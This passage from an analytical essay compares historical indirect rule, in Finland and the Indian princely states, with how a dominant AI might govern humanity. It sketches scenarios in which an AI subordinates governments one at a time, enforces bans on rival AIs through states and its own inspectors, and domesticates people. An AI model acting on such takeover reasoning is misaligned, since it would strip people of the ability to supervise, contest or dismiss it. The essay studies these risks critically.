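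Relative power determined the terms of Finland's settlement, if power includes the losses a state would suffer by using it. Finland could not have won, and already holding its 1939 territory did not protect it. It kept most of that territory because Moscow's losses in taking the rest would have outweighed the gain. Both sides used the 1940 border as a ready-made line, but that border was the result of an earlier war.

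Finland's position then improved. Moscow extended the deadline for reparations to eight years, cut the total by about a quarter in 1948 and returned Porkkala in 1956, 38 years early. But it also interfered in Finnish politics. In 1961 it asked for military consultations under the 1948 treaty, and soon afterwards the main rival of its preferred candidate, President Urho Kekkonen, withdrew from the coming election. Finland fits Lake's theory only in part. It complied for decades and avoided a conflict, but the Soviet Union was itself the main danger Finland needed protection from.

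### The Indian princely states

Britain governed roughly three-fifths of India directly and the rest through several hundred princes. From 1798 the East India Company, a trading firm that had become a government with its own army, signed treaties called subsidiary alliances. The prince gave up his foreign policy and paid for a force of Company troops, and a British official called the Resident advised him at court. A prince who fell behind on payments could lose land. The ruler of Awadh, in northern India, gave up about half his territory in 1801. The system cost the Company little because the princes collected the taxes and paid for the troops, which also enforced the princes' obedience.

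Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, applied what became known as the doctrine of lapse. If the Hindu ruler of a dependent state died without a natural heir, the Company refused to recognise an adopted son, although Hindu law allowed adoption, and took the state. Three annexations show how this worked:

- **Satara (1849).** The British had created this state in 1818 out of the defeated Maratha empire and had chosen its first raja. They later deposed him and put his brother on the throne. When the brother died, they took the state.
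- **Nagpur.** The ruler died without an heir in 1853, and the Company annexed his kingdom.
- **Jhansi.** Its chiefs had once paid tribute to the head of the Maratha government. The British had taken over his rights and claimed that these included the power to refuse an adopted heir. In 1854 they gave the late ruler's widow, Lakshmibai, a pension of 60,000 rupees and ordered her to leave the fort.

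By then most reasons for indirect rule had weakened. The British had defeated the Marathas and, by 1849, the Sikhs, so the princes had no rival power to turn to. Their treaties left them with few troops of their own. Dalhousie was also building railways and a telegraph network, which made distant provinces easier to run. Besides cheaper administration, he wanted the revenue and believed that British officials would govern better.

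Dalhousie underestimated the resistance his annexations would provoke. In 1857 a mutiny in the Company's army grew into a rebellion across northern India. Lakshmibai became one of its leaders, as did Nana Saheb, the adopted son of the last head of the Maratha government. The Company had refused to continue his father's pension to him. Many princes stayed loyal and helped the British win. In 1858 the British Crown took over from the Company and promised the princes that it would annex no more land. It later allowed them to adopt heirs. Most of their states survived until 1947.

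Relative power determined the terms here even more clearly than in Finland. Prior holdings determined which family ruled which district, since the treaties largely kept the territorial divisions the British found. But the British respected those holdings only while doing so was less of a burden than annexation, and the princes received the promise of 1858 because other people had rebelled.

Britain's promise to the princes ended when it left in 1947, and India and Pakistan pressed them to join. Hyderabad, the richest state, held out until the Indian army invaded in September 1948. India paid the former rulers pensions, which it abolished in 1971. A settlement with a dominant AI might fail in the same way if a successor with different goals replaced that AI.

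### Which reasons would hold for a dominant AI

The usual reasons for ruling indirectly are that administration is costly, that local rulers know things an outsider doesn't, that rival powers could intervene, and that the territory is far away.

Administration would be the first to change, because an AI could run copies of itself instead of hiring thousands of officials as the British did. While it had few robots, it would still need people for physical work, such as guarding buildings or repairing roads, and it might find it easiest to give orders through existing governments. Later, running a country directly and supervising its government would both consist mostly of watching people and acting on what the AI saw. The two costs would then be nearly equal, as in the last column of the table, and people could gain little by offering to govern themselves.

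Local knowledge would probably matter less too. A British official in 1800 might not know who owed taxes in a village. An AI trained on human writing already knows the languages, laws and customs of most countries, and could read their records. People could still hide things that nobody writes down, but an AI would need that knowledge mainly if it wanted something from them. An AI with no use for human work would need to know only whether people were building something dangerous.

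No rival could defeat a dominant AI, so people could not benefit from its fear of rivals, as Finland probably benefited from the Soviet Union's. Distance would give people little protection, because a signal can cross the Earth in about a tenth of a second and an AI could keep copies of itself everywhere. Distance could matter again if the AI moved most of its activity to other stars. Earth would then be a remote province, and a copy left in charge would have to wait years for instructions.

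The strongest reason for indirect rule may be that an AI could leave governments to enforce a ban on building a rival. Governments already have police, customs officers and inspectors, so this might take fewer resources than searching every building. Such a ban would resemble Finland's promise not to let its territory be used against its neighbour. But a government might secretly break the ban to escape the AI's control, so the AI would probably want its own inspectors as well, much as the British kept Residents at the princes' courts. As inspection came to take fewer resources, the government would become less useful to the AI.

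The AI might also be able to bring governments under its authority one at a time. Lake describes how a dominant state can side with one country in its disputes, which gives that country's neighbours a reason to accept the same authority to avoid a disadvantage. The United States used a version of this in Europe after 1945, when it could threaten to rearm Germany if the other Western countries rejected its terms. An AI that offered to protect one government could put pressure on the next, and humanity as a whole might never get to decide whether to accept the AI's authority.

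Several AIs of similar strength would restore some of the reasons for restraint. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* models an AI that controls one area and could take everything its people produce. If it does, they can move part of their productive capacity to a rival that takes less. Suppose that taking everything is worth 10 to the AI this year but only 2 a year afterwards, and that taking a smaller share is worth 6 every year. The AI does better with the smaller share if

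δ × (10 − 2) ≥ 10 − 6, so δ ≥ 0.5

where δ again measures patience. A patient AI would therefore show restraint. The model also implies that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers propose as a way to make them safer, could make a powerful one more predatory.

The threat to leave works, however, only if a rival would take less, and the rivals might all take the same or agree not to compete. People can't take mines and farmland with them, so if the AIs wanted land and energy more than human work, people who fled would bring a new host little that it wanted. Rivalry would help most by giving people the kind of leverage Finland had, when a stronger side settles quickly because it needs its forces elsewhere. But it could also leave a human country as exposed as Fazal's buffer states.

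### Vassals, pets and wards

Hardly any writers in 2025 and 2026 seem to have compared people under AI to vassals or protectorates. The nearest comparison is with colonial rule. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from an AI, treats the East India Company as a model of how AI systems brought in to manage trade, logistics or finance could end up governing. It also cites the Ming general who let the Manchus through the Great Wall in 1644 to help put down a rebellion, which helped them take China. These examples describe how a stronger party gains control better than how it treats people afterwards.

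Comparisons with animals are more common. In a lecture titled *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, Jones (2026), a computer scientist, describes domestication as a trade of freedom for comfort that begins without force. Wolves that stayed near human campfires got food and warmth, and their descendants became dogs. Jones uses different pets to illustrate the lives people might lead beside AI. A dog gets everything it needs but depends on its owner, while a cat can leave and refuse. A fish lives in a tank that someone else designed, and stays healthy only while its keeper is kind and competent. His examples are products already on sale, such as sensors that monitor old people at home. He wants designers to intervene less and leave people more room to choose, even when they choose badly.

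Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* uses a stricter test, under which an animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. *Are we the Wolves now?* describes a scenario in which an AI uses that control to breed calmer, more manageable people. Even if those people were content, they would not have made a bargain, because the AI would have chosen what they wanted.

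*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that slavery is a poor way to get work out of people, that an advanced AI could keep them well with a negligible share of its resources, and that even selfish humans set aside large areas of land for wildlife. But people protect wildlife because some of them care about animals, and much of the protected land is steep, remote or poor for farming. The wildlife example is therefore weak evidence about how an AI would act if it didn't care about people or if it wanted their land.

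A vassal has some leverage over its overlord, while a pet depends on its owner's affection. If people lost their leverage over AI, as Mohseni expects, they would become less like vassals and more like pets, even if the written terms stayed the same.

For this reason, a kind ruler may not be enough. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) discusses the republican tradition in political theory, which holds that a ruler, however benevolent, dominates people who have no effective way to contest its decisions. The paper finds more promise in treating an AI as a trustee that governs on people's behalf, but people must be able to supervise and dismiss the trustee. Lake's theory has the same requirement. Authority lasts because subordinates can withdraw their recognition, and the dominant state would lose something if they did.

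*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that dependence on their populations has restrained states, and that a state run largely by AI might treat its citizens as threats or inconveniences to manage. Human governments could therefore lose this restraint before any AI rules in its own name. If an AI ruled indirectly through such a state, it would need to satisfy only the government, which would have little reason to pass any of the benefits on to its citizens.

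Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) discusses a gentler version, in which a powerful AI that loves humanity acts as a benevolent dictator. It cites a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI systems might one day use their own judgement to hand out resources to people. People in that economy could be very comfortable, but their income, like the pension the British gave Lakshmibai, would depend entirely on the side that paid it.
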